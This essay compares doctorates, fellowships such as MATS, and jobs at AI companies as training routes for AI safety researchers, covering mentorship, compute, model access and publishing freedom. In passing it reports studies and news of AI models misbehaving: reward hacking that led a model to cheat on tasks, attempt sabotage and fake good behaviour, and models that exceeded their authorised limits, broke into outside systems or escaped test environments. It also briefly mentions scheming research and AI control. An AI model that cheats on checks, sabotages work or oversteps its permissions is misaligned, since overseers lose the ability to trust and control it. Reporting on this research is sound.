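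Research leads may also struggle to find a suitable place to work. One who commented on the forum copy of Gleave and colleagues' post found the options unattractive. According to the comment, large funders mostly wanted proposals in a few areas they had chosen, while smaller funders could take more than three months to decide and then pay for only a year. Academia meant moving, teaching a lot and earning well below what a company pays people to carry out somebody else's ideas. The commenter wanted an organisation that would hire research leads to pursue their own interests, and found it hard to recommend becoming one until something like that existed. Nonprofits have more money now, as LawZero's government funding shows, but funding an organisation with its own agenda doesn't give a new research lead a place to pursue a different one.

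### Why a doctorate may be poor training

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also bases its argument on feedback but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. PhD projects last months or years, and students often find out only long afterwards whether the work succeeded. They often work alone and may see their supervisor once a week. The supervisor has many other students on other topics, so may not be an expert on theirs. At a company or nonprofit, newcomers typically check in with a manager more often and have a team to learn from.

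Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. The weekly meeting that sounds like thin supervision in the former student's post is twice that minimum if it lasts an hour. The two posts agree on more than their titles suggest. The former student says the quality of the mentor ultimately outweighs everything else about a learning environment, and counts building research taste as a good reason to do a doctorate. Gleave thinks most criticisms of doctorates are correct, but that the alternatives are usually worse.

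The time commitment is harder to dismiss. Doctorates last three to seven years depending on the country, and the former student recommends direct work to anyone who would do one mainly to build skills or credibility. Many students are also unhappy. They work on hard problems with little structure, and a rejected paper or a rival who publishes first can wipe out months of work. Gleave also worries about students' mental health, but he suspects that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits may be no better off.

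Alex Irpan took the industry route, skipping a doctorate and joining Google Research through a one-year residency. After five years there, he concluded that his research ability would probably have been about the same if he had done one, but with a wide range of possible outcomes. Nobody at a company has to mentor a newcomer, and the more the leadership sets the direction, the less practice a newcomer gets at setting it. But a surprising number of his colleagues said their professors had been too busy to help much compared with their labmates. Some of his own labmates at Google had already finished doctorates, so more people were able to mentor him, even if fewer were obliged to.

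Irpan also thought that a bad match hurts a student more than an employee, because a supervisor has more power over a student than a manager has over an employee. Students can reduce the risk by talking to the supervisor's current group before they accept a place. He learned to write better code at Google than most doctoral programmes teach. A university would have given him more chances to teach, which forces people to clarify their ideas. He worked on robots rather than safety, and he got into Google's first residency, when competition was lighter.

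Gleave enjoyed his doctorate and recommends doing one. The former student says quitting turned out great, and Irpan has no regrets about never starting. People tend to be glad they took the path they did, so their accounts are better evidence of how each setting works than of which one trains people better. Nobody seems to have compared similar people who took different paths.

A commenter who promotes a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, and so has an interest in the answer, told the former student that anyone who wants to do research should take a doctorate if they can get one. The commenter's reason was that doctoral funding is the easiest research funding to get without already having a doctorate. Students can also attend fellowships and training programmes along the way. The commenter recommended working in a normal job first, to find out whether one is really interested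 in research or just reluctant to leave university.

Readers of Gleave's post argued about how many researchers each setting would train, as well as how good they would be. One called academia the only system that would produce high-quality researchers at scale over the next few years, and described MATS as great but tiny. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities (alignment is the part of safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). This reader wasn't happy about that, but thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most doctorates, except possibly at DeepMind.

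The bet would be hard to settle because someone would have to decide who gets credit for a person who learned research at a university and safety at a company. But events seem to be moving in the second reader's favor. Transformer reports that companies and nonprofits, which have more resources and move faster, increasingly do the safety work that universities might have done. Even the first reader worried that many academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry, and Cho describes companies competing for both professors and their students. If supervisors keep leaving, companies could end up training most of the field, even if a good doctorate trains researchers better.

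80,000 Hours counts leading AI companies among the best places to gain AI-specific "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and reputation that help later on, but warns that some jobs there could do substantial harm. For someone choosing between offers, the people they would work with matter more than the type of institution. Gleave says the best option on one path is usually far better than the typical option on another, and he would probably take an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. He would ask how good a researcher and mentor a potential supervisor is, how interested they are in safety, and how much choice of projects they allow. Most of these questions apply equally well to a manager.

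### What is the degree itself worth?

AI companies seem to care little about a doctorate as a credential, whatever its value as training. The former student calls machine learning and AI safety "very non-credentialist" and points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These examples show that a senior research post at these companies doesn't require a doctorate, but both people are exceptional, so an ordinary applicant can't infer much about their own chances from them.

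Commenters on Gleave's post gave a similar account of hiring. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without doctorates, many of whom had only a bachelor's degree, and that DeepMind had required a doctorate for research scientists, though not for engineers, but was becoming less strict. One commenter had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine learning papers with little mentorship, and warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case. These remarks are informal, and they describe people who had other evidence that they could do the work.

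A doctorate more or less forces students to produce that evidence. Irpan planned to publish enough at Google that nobody would care that he had no doctorate, but he says this didn't go perfectly. He worked on large projects, and readers tend to remember a paper with many authors by the company's name. His blog did more for his reputation than his papers. He also warned that companies ignore credentials only while they can't find enough people, and that once they can, they will filter by degree first. He had heard that electrical engineering firms once hired people with only a bachelor's degree and now mostly want a master's. Many more people now apply to MATS, so his warning may soon hold for AI safety too.

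A doctorate still matters outside the companies. Nearly every faculty post requires one, and Irpan accepted from the start that his plan ruled out an academic career. The former student thinks a doctorate adds credibility in governance and could help people rise in some organisations. That makes sense for work such as advising ministers or giving expert testimony, where an audience that can't judge the research itself has to rely on other signals, such as a degree. A doctorate also offers several years of stable employment, which solves a visa problem for some people.

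Krueger's 2022 claim that universities train and credential people quickly is weaker for credentials than for training. Students learn throughout a doctorate and can publish in their first year, but they get the title only at the end. A student who starts a five-year programme in 2027 would finish in 2032, which will probably be too late on Kokotajlo's forecast. A student who leaves after three years keeps the skills and papers but has no doctorate to show an official or a hiring committee.

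### Fellowship programmes

Fellowships take months rather than years. The main phase of MATS's summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. Fellows received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and support from a research manager. Over four years, 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors had taken part in MATS.

The total training time is modest. If every fellow had stayed for just 12 weeks, it would be about 103 years, or roughly what three professors with eight students each provide in four years. The true total is higher because some fellows stay for an extension, but a few months is still very little time to learn to lead research. At one a week, Gleave's verdicts would number about a dozen in 12 weeks.

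Fellowships change Krueger's comparison between academic and company mentors. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so company researchers can now train people their employers haven't hired. A company researcher who took one fellow a year would train five more people over five years. That would raise Krueger's figure for company researchers from 3 to 8, close to the 10 for an academic, though a fellow gets 12 weeks of training, compared with years for a doctoral student.

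MATS's published outcomes look impressive. It says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research. According to its retrospective, 75% of the 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension phase published results in some form, and conferences accepted 57% of that work. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 33% were pursuing independent research, which Gleave thinks leaves people without a mentor. Not all alumni go into safety. The MATS alumni report from the same year includes one person on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the model that later safety training starts from, and another who combined pretraining with alignment.

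It is hard to know how much of this MATS caused. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 120 got offers, according to an unsigned and apparently machine-written analysis of data from MATS (2026). Anyone picked from so many applicants had a good chance of doing well without the programme. Many fellows were also already heading into safety. When MATS asked the scholars of winter 2023–24 what they might have done otherwise, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% named independent alignment research with one. Another 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and the programme could have made a larger difference for them.

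The selection data also show that applications reveal little about how fellows will perform. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate fellows on their skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Information in the applications accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

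Selection could still explain the outcomes. These figures compare fellows only with one another, after MATS had turned away almost everyone else, and differences among people who all passed a demanding filter are bound to be hard to predict. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed out. The summer 2026 programme put about 63 people on its waiting list, and any who never got a place would make a reasonable comparison group in a few years.

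In a 2025 alumni survey summarised in the same MATS analysis, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill. A stronger résumé got 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. These last three help people get hired, and together they got more than twice as many mentions as skill. Satisfied alumni are more likely to answer such a survey, and few people can reliably say which part of a programme got them a job. But the pattern fits what a 12-week programme could plausibly achieve. In a field that puts little weight on degrees, a known researcher's word that someone does good work can serve much the same purpose as a degree.

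A company that runs its own scheme, as Anthropic does, can also watch people work for months before deciding whether to hire them. Irpan's residency at Google worked this way. He did research from the first day, used the year to test whether he wanted to continue, and by the end had convinced enough colleagues to give him research roles on later projects. The outcomes of such schemes are even harder to interpret, because the company that trains the fellows also decides which of them to hire.

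A fellowship can also come before or during a doctorate. The former student recommends trying a fellowship, an internship or a job first, since people who have done so know better what they want from a doctorate and whether they need one. A twelve-week fellowship takes about a twentieth as long as a five-year programme, but that is enough time to find out whether one likes the work, and perhaps to get a reference from someone a future supervisor would trust.

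## What can a researcher do inside an AI company but not at a university?

Researchers at an AI company can work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they have far more computing power than researchers at a university. They may also get some say in what the company builds and releases. Few research projects need all of this and many need none, so the case for joining a company depends heavily on what someone wants to study.

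### Unreleased models and training pipelines

Normally, only a company's own staff can freely inspect the internal calculations of its best models, retrain them, or see how the company trained them, including the data, the practice tasks and the rules for scoring the models' attempts. Outsiders can send questions to any released model and study the answers. With an open-weight model, they can also inspect the internal calculations and retrain it.

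Two studies of the same problem illustrate the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used open-weight models and a retraining service that OpenAI sells to customers, so a doctoral student could have done the same. But a company is unlikely to deliberately train a product on insecure code. The study therefore left open whether ordinary training could cause similar misbehavior.

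In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, a team based mainly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training pipeline. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and fake good behaviour. Outsiders could have written similar tasks, but they couldn't have known how closely those tasks resembled the ones a company uses. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating.

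Company access also helps researchers study models that are already public. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's released models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. An outside researcher may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

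Theoretical work and much criticism don't require such access. For example, anyone with the published papers could make the argument in a 2025 paper on "scheming" (when an AI secretly pursues its own aims). According to Transformer, the paper compared scheming research with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago and warned that a tight-knit group of worried researchers might read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

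Unreleased models are also useful as research assistants on any topic. But university researchers have released models, so the added benefit of internal ones must be much smaller than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over working without AI.

### How much of this does a junior employee get?

In his 2022 update, Krueger guessed that a junior employee might not be much better placed than an academic. He had the impression that working with a large model was still clunky even inside a company, and that retraining one was very expensive. He also thought companies favoured large group projects, and assumed that their leaders directed these. He asked people at the companies to correct him.

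A commenter replied on behalf of DeepMind and took the points one at a time.

- The commenter called the clunkiness "mostly false". Large models are awkward for everyone, partly because they may not fit on a single chip, but for common uses an employee can rely on tools that colleagues have already written.
- Retraining was indeed expensive.
- DeepMind did favour large group projects, compared with academia.
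- It was mostly false that the leadership directed them.

According to the reply, Krueger was wrong about convenience but largely right about cost. A new employee could easily study a large model, but couldn't expect to retrain one whenever they liked, and would probably work on a shared project. The reply was one person's account of one company four years ago. Transformer later reported that some employees say they have little more access than academics, which suggests that access still depends on the team. An applicant can ask which models the team uses and whether new staff can retrain them.

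### How far behind are outsiders?

Krueger was right that open-weight models would continue to exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

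Open-weight models may be more than four months behind the best closed models. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, they were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so their staff have a larger lead than a comparison of released models suggests.

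The delay matters when a question is about something only the newest models do. If only the newest models can detect that they are being tested, for example, a student can't use older ones to study whether detecting a test changes a model's behavior. A student who wants to know how language models store facts can still work on a model from last spring. The time a project takes adds to the delay. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 authors and found that the median project lasted about four months. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots.) An outsider who starts with the best open-weight model may therefore finish with results about a model that is eight months behind.

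Companies give some outsiders access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* from October 2026. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts. At the highest level, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

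This scheme follows pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to embed outside evaluators. The details are still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for that work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

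The pledges make evaluation nonprofits more attractive to a newcomer, since a few of their staff can now see things that once required a company job. But few graduates can get one of the six places at METR, and these schemes are for evaluators, not doctoral students. Students have a less formal route through internships and joint projects, which *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, lists among the ways academics get to use company computing clusters. A student who spent a summer or two at a company during a doctorate would have some inside access, but only while the internship lasted.

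### Computing power

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power they had for a single project. They typically reported having four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud provider. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small and was recruited through word of mouth, social media and academic chat groups.

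They then estimated how long such machines would take to train a model. They timed a few training steps on each type of GPU, using different combinations of methods for speeding up training, and multiplied the best time per step by the number of steps needed. The table gives their estimates for training Pythia, a family of language models built for research, from scratch. The A100 was a common GPU in universities at the time. The H100 was the newest, and only 10% of the academics had access to any.

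| Size of model (parameters) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

University researchers can train small models, but a safety study often has to train several versions to compare them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether removing text about biological threats from the training data would make a model hard to misuse later. The filtered models strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. On four A100 GPUs, training one model of that size would take nearly half a year, and the whole study would take longer than most students could wait. But the work came largely from EleutherAI, a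 nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, so getting this much computing power doesn't always require a company job.

Most research starts from a model that someone else has trained. Hao and colleagues collected papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. Initial training was the only stage of model development that took significantly more GPUs than the others. The emergent misalignment experiments on insecure code are typical of what a university can do, because retraining an existing model on a few thousand examples takes little compute.

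Hao and colleagues also found no clear difference between universities and companies in the number of GPUs per paper. This is limited evidence of equality, because only about 17% of the papers reported a number and companies may never publish their largest experiments. When the researchers compared total computing power rather than GPU counts, companies dominated the top of the range. Institutions with more computing power also tended to produce papers with more citations, though famous institutions attract both money and citations.

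University researchers struggle most with questions about scale. They can develop a method for detecting when a small model is lying and show that it works. Showing that it still works on a model a hundred times larger takes either a very large grant or help from a company. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI could not identify any from academia.

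*Why I chose OpenAI over academia* describes why Zellers turned down every faculty offer in 2022 to join OpenAI. Zellers built systems that combine language and vision, and estimated that one project might take years of student time and over $100,000 of computing. Zellers also feared that no academics would still be working on such systems by the time a new professor came up for tenure, in about seven years. Most safety research depends much less on scale than Zellers's field, which was building more capable systems.

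Universities also vary greatly in how much computing power they have. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 H100 GPUs, the same week Meta announced it would buy 350,000. *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) puts UT Austin's total above 5,000. The whole university shares these GPUs, and a frontier training run that year took about twenty times as many. But a student there may be able to attempt experiments that are impossible elsewhere, so it is worth asking about a department's machines before accepting a place.

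Students elsewhere in the United States can apply for national resources. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The government is now setting up a permanent version. But grants have become harder to win. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in its 2025 financial year, down from 26% a year earlier.

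### Who publishes safety research?

Most published safety research comes from outside AI companies, which suggests that safety research doesn't generally need company resources. But the companies' share depends a lot on who counts as a safety researcher.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on the "safety and reliability" of generative AI from six leading universities and five AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It splits the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked. The universities produced 438 papers and the companies 255, or about 73 per university and 51 per company. Safety made up 20% of the companies' generative AI research and 14% of the universities'. The companies' safety work was mostly on testing and alignment, with little on policy or on risks that appear after release.

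A count of all papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019 covers many more institutions. An AI model read 55,794 titles and abstracts and classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Only about 600 of these had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations, companies, fellowships and funders on a prepared list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers had such a link, so most of the recent growth came from people outside the established safety community, many of them presumably at universities.

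Companies often take part in work that others lead. In the same count, Google DeepMind was the leading organisation on 42 papers, compared with 48 for MATS and 46 for the Montreal institute Mila, but it had at least one author on 107. Some company researchers evidently supply help, and perhaps access, to projects based elsewhere, so an outsider with the right co-author can get part of what an employee has.

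Paper counts miss a lot of company research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by searching their websites and looking for first authors who worked there. It could not include unpublished work, which companies may keep to themselves for commercial reasons or because nobody has time to write it up. Counts also give a landmark result and a minor one equal weight. In a hand-picked collection of 200 papers that practitioners regard as important, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of them than any university. Some subjects barely appear at conferences. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to.

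### Influence over what gets built and released

A researcher outside a company can publish a better safety method but can't make anybody use it. This matters little for work that any developer could adopt later or that is meant to inform governments, but a great deal for tests of a particular model before release, because the results are useful mainly to people who can delay the release.

Safety testing can change what a company does, even with a flagship product. In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

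A junior employee could quite possibly have contributed one of the tests, or a careful reading of the records in which the model overstepped its limits. A beginner who noticed a failure that others had missed could have made a large difference. But OpenAI would probably have tested the model without any particular beginner, and managers made the decision. They also had other reasons to be careful, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the tests did not delay OpenAI's releases for long, though the company may have fixed the problem before then.

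However, Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is evidence that junior researchers inside a company have little influence over its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic probably has more employees who worry about catastrophic risk than any other large AI company, yet it still made this change. A junior researcher could probably have done little beyond objecting or resigning. Better research could have made safeguards cheaper or quicker to build, but Anthropic would still have faced competition.

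Employees have more influence when they act together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list (Pacing the Frontier, 2026). The statement called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that it did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed, so it is hard to tell whether junior staff were pushing their leaders or agreeing with them.

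Working with outsiders to influence a company can be risky. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

People can also have influence without a company job. METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. METR needed Anthropic's data but had no authority over anything Anthropic built. For a beginner, influence over releases seems the weakest of the companies' advantages, because it mostly comes with seniority. It is a stronger reason to stay at a company for ten years than to join one for two, and a beginner may not have ten years if timelines are short.

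### Does safety work at a company speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI think nobody should take these jobs, even on a safety team. They argue that companies use any research that helps them, including research that began as safety work. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. It was meant to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. Engineers trying to make a model more capable can even use a test for dangerous abilities as a target.

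They also object that safety teams make the companies look responsible, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". Company leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, point to their own safety research, and conclude that they must build it quickly before somebody worse does. On this view, a safety researcher helps the company just by working there, whatever the results of the research.

Safety research at an AI company can speed up AI, but how much depends on the project. Work on making models more helpful is likely to speed it up, whereas work on detecting sabotage by a model probably does so much less. Moving to a university doesn't remove the problem, because an academic who publishes a useful training method gives it to every company. Critics of the companies acknowledge that the companies have produced some of the best alignment and interpretability research, but they reply that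 far more effort goes into making AI powerful and that one more safety researcher won't change that.

But that reply weakens their own argument, because if one beginner is too few to noticeably improve safety, one is also too few to noticeably speed up AI. People who defend taking the job sometimes make the opposite mistake of saying somebody else would do any harmful part of it anyway, while crediting the new hire with all of the good. Taking the job does little harm or good if an equally careful person would have taken it otherwise, but the case for taking it is stronger if the alternative was someone who cared less about safety.

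Choosing projects well does less to answer the objection that researchers lend the company credibility. An unknown graduate adds little to a company's reputation, but a well-known researcher can add a lot, so the problem grows with the influence that makes staying worthwhile. How much it matters also depends on what the researcher thinks of the company. Someone who believes that a careful company at the frontier improves the outcome may be glad to lend it credibility, while someone who thinks all frontier development should stop has good reason to work elsewhere, even with older models and less compute.

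## How free are researchers to choose their questions and speak out?

Someone who disagrees with an AI company's plans may still take a job there, expecting to study what they think matters and to object in public if necessary. Their freedom to do either depends on the company's rules and how it applies them. Universities have fewer rules about what people say, but they influence what people study in other ways.

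### Pressures at a university

Doctoral students have about as much freedom as their supervisor allows. A supervisor who has won a grant to study one topic has to produce results on it, and a student who is paid from that grant will probably have to help. Krueger said in 2022 that funding tends to bring freedom, so a student with a personal scholarship can more easily decline that work.

Students who want a faculty job also need papers at leading conferences. Krueger thought they might have to go along with academic incentives to some extent. Students who plan to leave academia after the doctorate can care less about these incentives.

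In the discussion under Krueger's 2022 update, one researcher said that people often told him a topic was unpublishable, but that this was rarely true. He said an unfamiliar topic took more work to explain and justify. But he complained that people in machine learning overvalue new algorithms and undervalue careful evaluation and understanding how existing systems fail. Krueger replied that many senior people dislike this preference too. The preference matters more in safety than in most of machine learning, because so much safety research consists of finding out how systems fail. A student who shows that a popular safeguard doesn't work may have a harder time with reviewers than one who proposes a slightly better safeguard.

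The recent growth in safety papers at the main machine learning conferences suggests that reviewers have become more welcoming since then. Newer subjects such as AI control are still rare there, though that may be partly because few people have submitted papers on them.

Donors influence academics as well. US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, which gives private donors more influence. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, some of it at universities. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics who studied language had moved into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls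 the enthusiasm for this subject misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers with similar views. If he is right, a company can influence what students research even if they never work there.

### Pressures at a company

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the company's commercial side and that there had still been room for research with no obvious product application. He suspected this would be harder now. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind became much stricter about what their staff could publish.

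A former OpenAI employee described how the company reviewed papers and blog posts. Policy, communications and legal staff checked each draft for anything unflattering, and most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Researchers learned to anticipate this and had little reason to spend months on a result they doubted they could get cleared, so the review influenced which questions they studied. A former researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

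These are anonymous accounts from one company, and people who leave may have had worse experiences than people who stay. But the incentive they describe is easy to believe, since any company would review a paper more closely if it might frighten customers. An unpublished project also won't help a newcomer get their next job, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from using the findings elsewhere.

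### Do companies give up freedom when competition hardens?

David Bau, who spent 20 years making products in industry before he became an academic, argues in *Freedom and Purpose* (2025) that the two look alike only in good times. Researchers at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC could explore as freely as professors while their employers dominated their markets, and a university department in a boom can feel like a startup. Bau argues that when competition increases, companies protect their money, hardware and staff, giving up freedom if they must, whereas professors who lose research funding give up the money to protect their freedom to publish, speak and teach.

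Bau thinks company researchers who used to choose their own direction now have to keep secrets and work on whatever creates economic value. Students about to join a company often tell him that Google is different, or that OpenAI is a nonprofit, but he thinks recent years have proved them wrong. He loved working in industry and doesn't blame the companies for these limits, which he regards as part of the job.

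Bau's March 2025 prediction has held up well for technical information, and competition has become fiercer since. Anthropic kept its architectures, the basic designs of its models, even from METR's embedded staff because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share from a pilot project of its own, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Architectures also matter for safety. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired had warned colleagues that some possible new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. A researcher may be unable to publish such a warning without revealing a trade secret.

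Other evidence goes against Bau's argument. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced, despite the bad publicity, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic also published its study of the model that learned to cheat and then attempted sabotage. Staff at both companies have publicly criticised their employers more harshly than one would expect from Bau's argument.

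The half of his argument about universities is harder to test. Bau says only that academics should behave this way if they are good at their mission. American grants have become harder to win, so professors often face a choice between money and freedom, and the rush into interpretability suggests that some choose the money. Students give up income for whatever freedom they get. The average stipend for a doctorate in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

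### Is academic rigour worth the trouble?

A lot of safety research first appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people can post an idea the day they have it. Krueger argued in 2022 that work is much more valuable if it meets academic standards, because the wider machine learning community can then build on it. Without such standards, he argued, it is hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. He had heard that fashion and celebrity had an outsized influence on which research people praised on the forums.

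One commenter strongly agreed but thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work. He admitted that most such work turns out to be wrong, but said that many ideas come from it. Another replied that the dismissiveness follows directly from the emphasis on rigour, and that the harm is invisible because people can see the progress a rigorous field has made but not the progress it missed. This commenter would rather ask writers to be clear, and suggested that researchers might be required to make only half of their publications rigorous.

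Krueger doubted that clarity and rigour can be separated so easily. People on the forums argue about "optimization", for example, but without formal definitions or detailed experiments it isn't clear what they are claiming. He also thought people there had endorsed arguments that were wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". Machine learning researchers notice this and conclude that the people making the arguments are overconfident beginners.

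The discussion also produced the sensible compromise of letting the standard depend on how new an idea is. Somebody with a very new idea can present it informally to find out whether it is promising and where it confuses people. Once an idea has a large literature and its contributors keep misunderstanding each other, it needs definitions and experiments. The example given was mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained model pursues goals that differ from the ones it was trained on. A doctoral student could therefore post a rough idea on a forum and turn it into a paper if it holds up to criticism, though the university will probably give credit only for the paper.

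Transformer reports that language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. But academic review has problems too. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and so many overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has formally condemned the practice. Review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

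Machine learning researchers reduce the effect of this delay by posting their papers online before peer review. Writing a careful paper still takes time, and Hilton understands why someone who expects AGI within two years would rather do something else. In 2023 Krueger wrote that safety researchers outside academia had told him they didn't publish in the usual venues because they were too busy, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Short timelines might excuse being too busy, and a doctorate would teach researchers how to write papers. The last reason is worse, because people who talk only to their collaborators can end up reinventing methods that other researchers could have told them about.

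### Does a doctoral student get the professor's platform?

Krueger also wanted a faculty post because it would put him in a better position for public advocacy. Shah disagreed with much of the rest of Krueger's case but found this part the most persuasive. Krueger gave six reasons in *AI x-risk reduction*, but he had a faculty job when he wrote it. Most of the reasons about distance from companies also apply to students, but those about status and security don't.

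| Krueger's reason | Does it apply to a doctoral student? |
|---|---|
| A faculty post at a top-20 university has higher status than a research scientist's job | No |
| Many academics suspect technology company employees of being sell-outs or shills | Yes, unless a company pays for the student's work |
| No company is committed credibly enough to reducing the risk | Yes |
| Companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy | Yes, though a supervisor may not either |
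| Companies are unlikely to support regulation that threatens their business | Yes |
| Tenure gives more security than a company job | No |

A student can therefore say nearly anything about AI companies, but few people will listen. Students who hope to work at one of these companies later may also hold back. Not all professors get the full benefit either. Krueger himself didn't yet have tenure in 2021. He was prepared to move anywhere in the world for a post, but would have reconsidered academia if he hadn't found one at a top-100 university.

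The platform also matters only to people who will use it, so a student who just wants to run experiments can give it very little weight. Krueger thought that radical changes in how governments control AI were probably necessary, and that achieving them would probably require political activism alongside critics of big technology companies. Shah was unsure about both claims.

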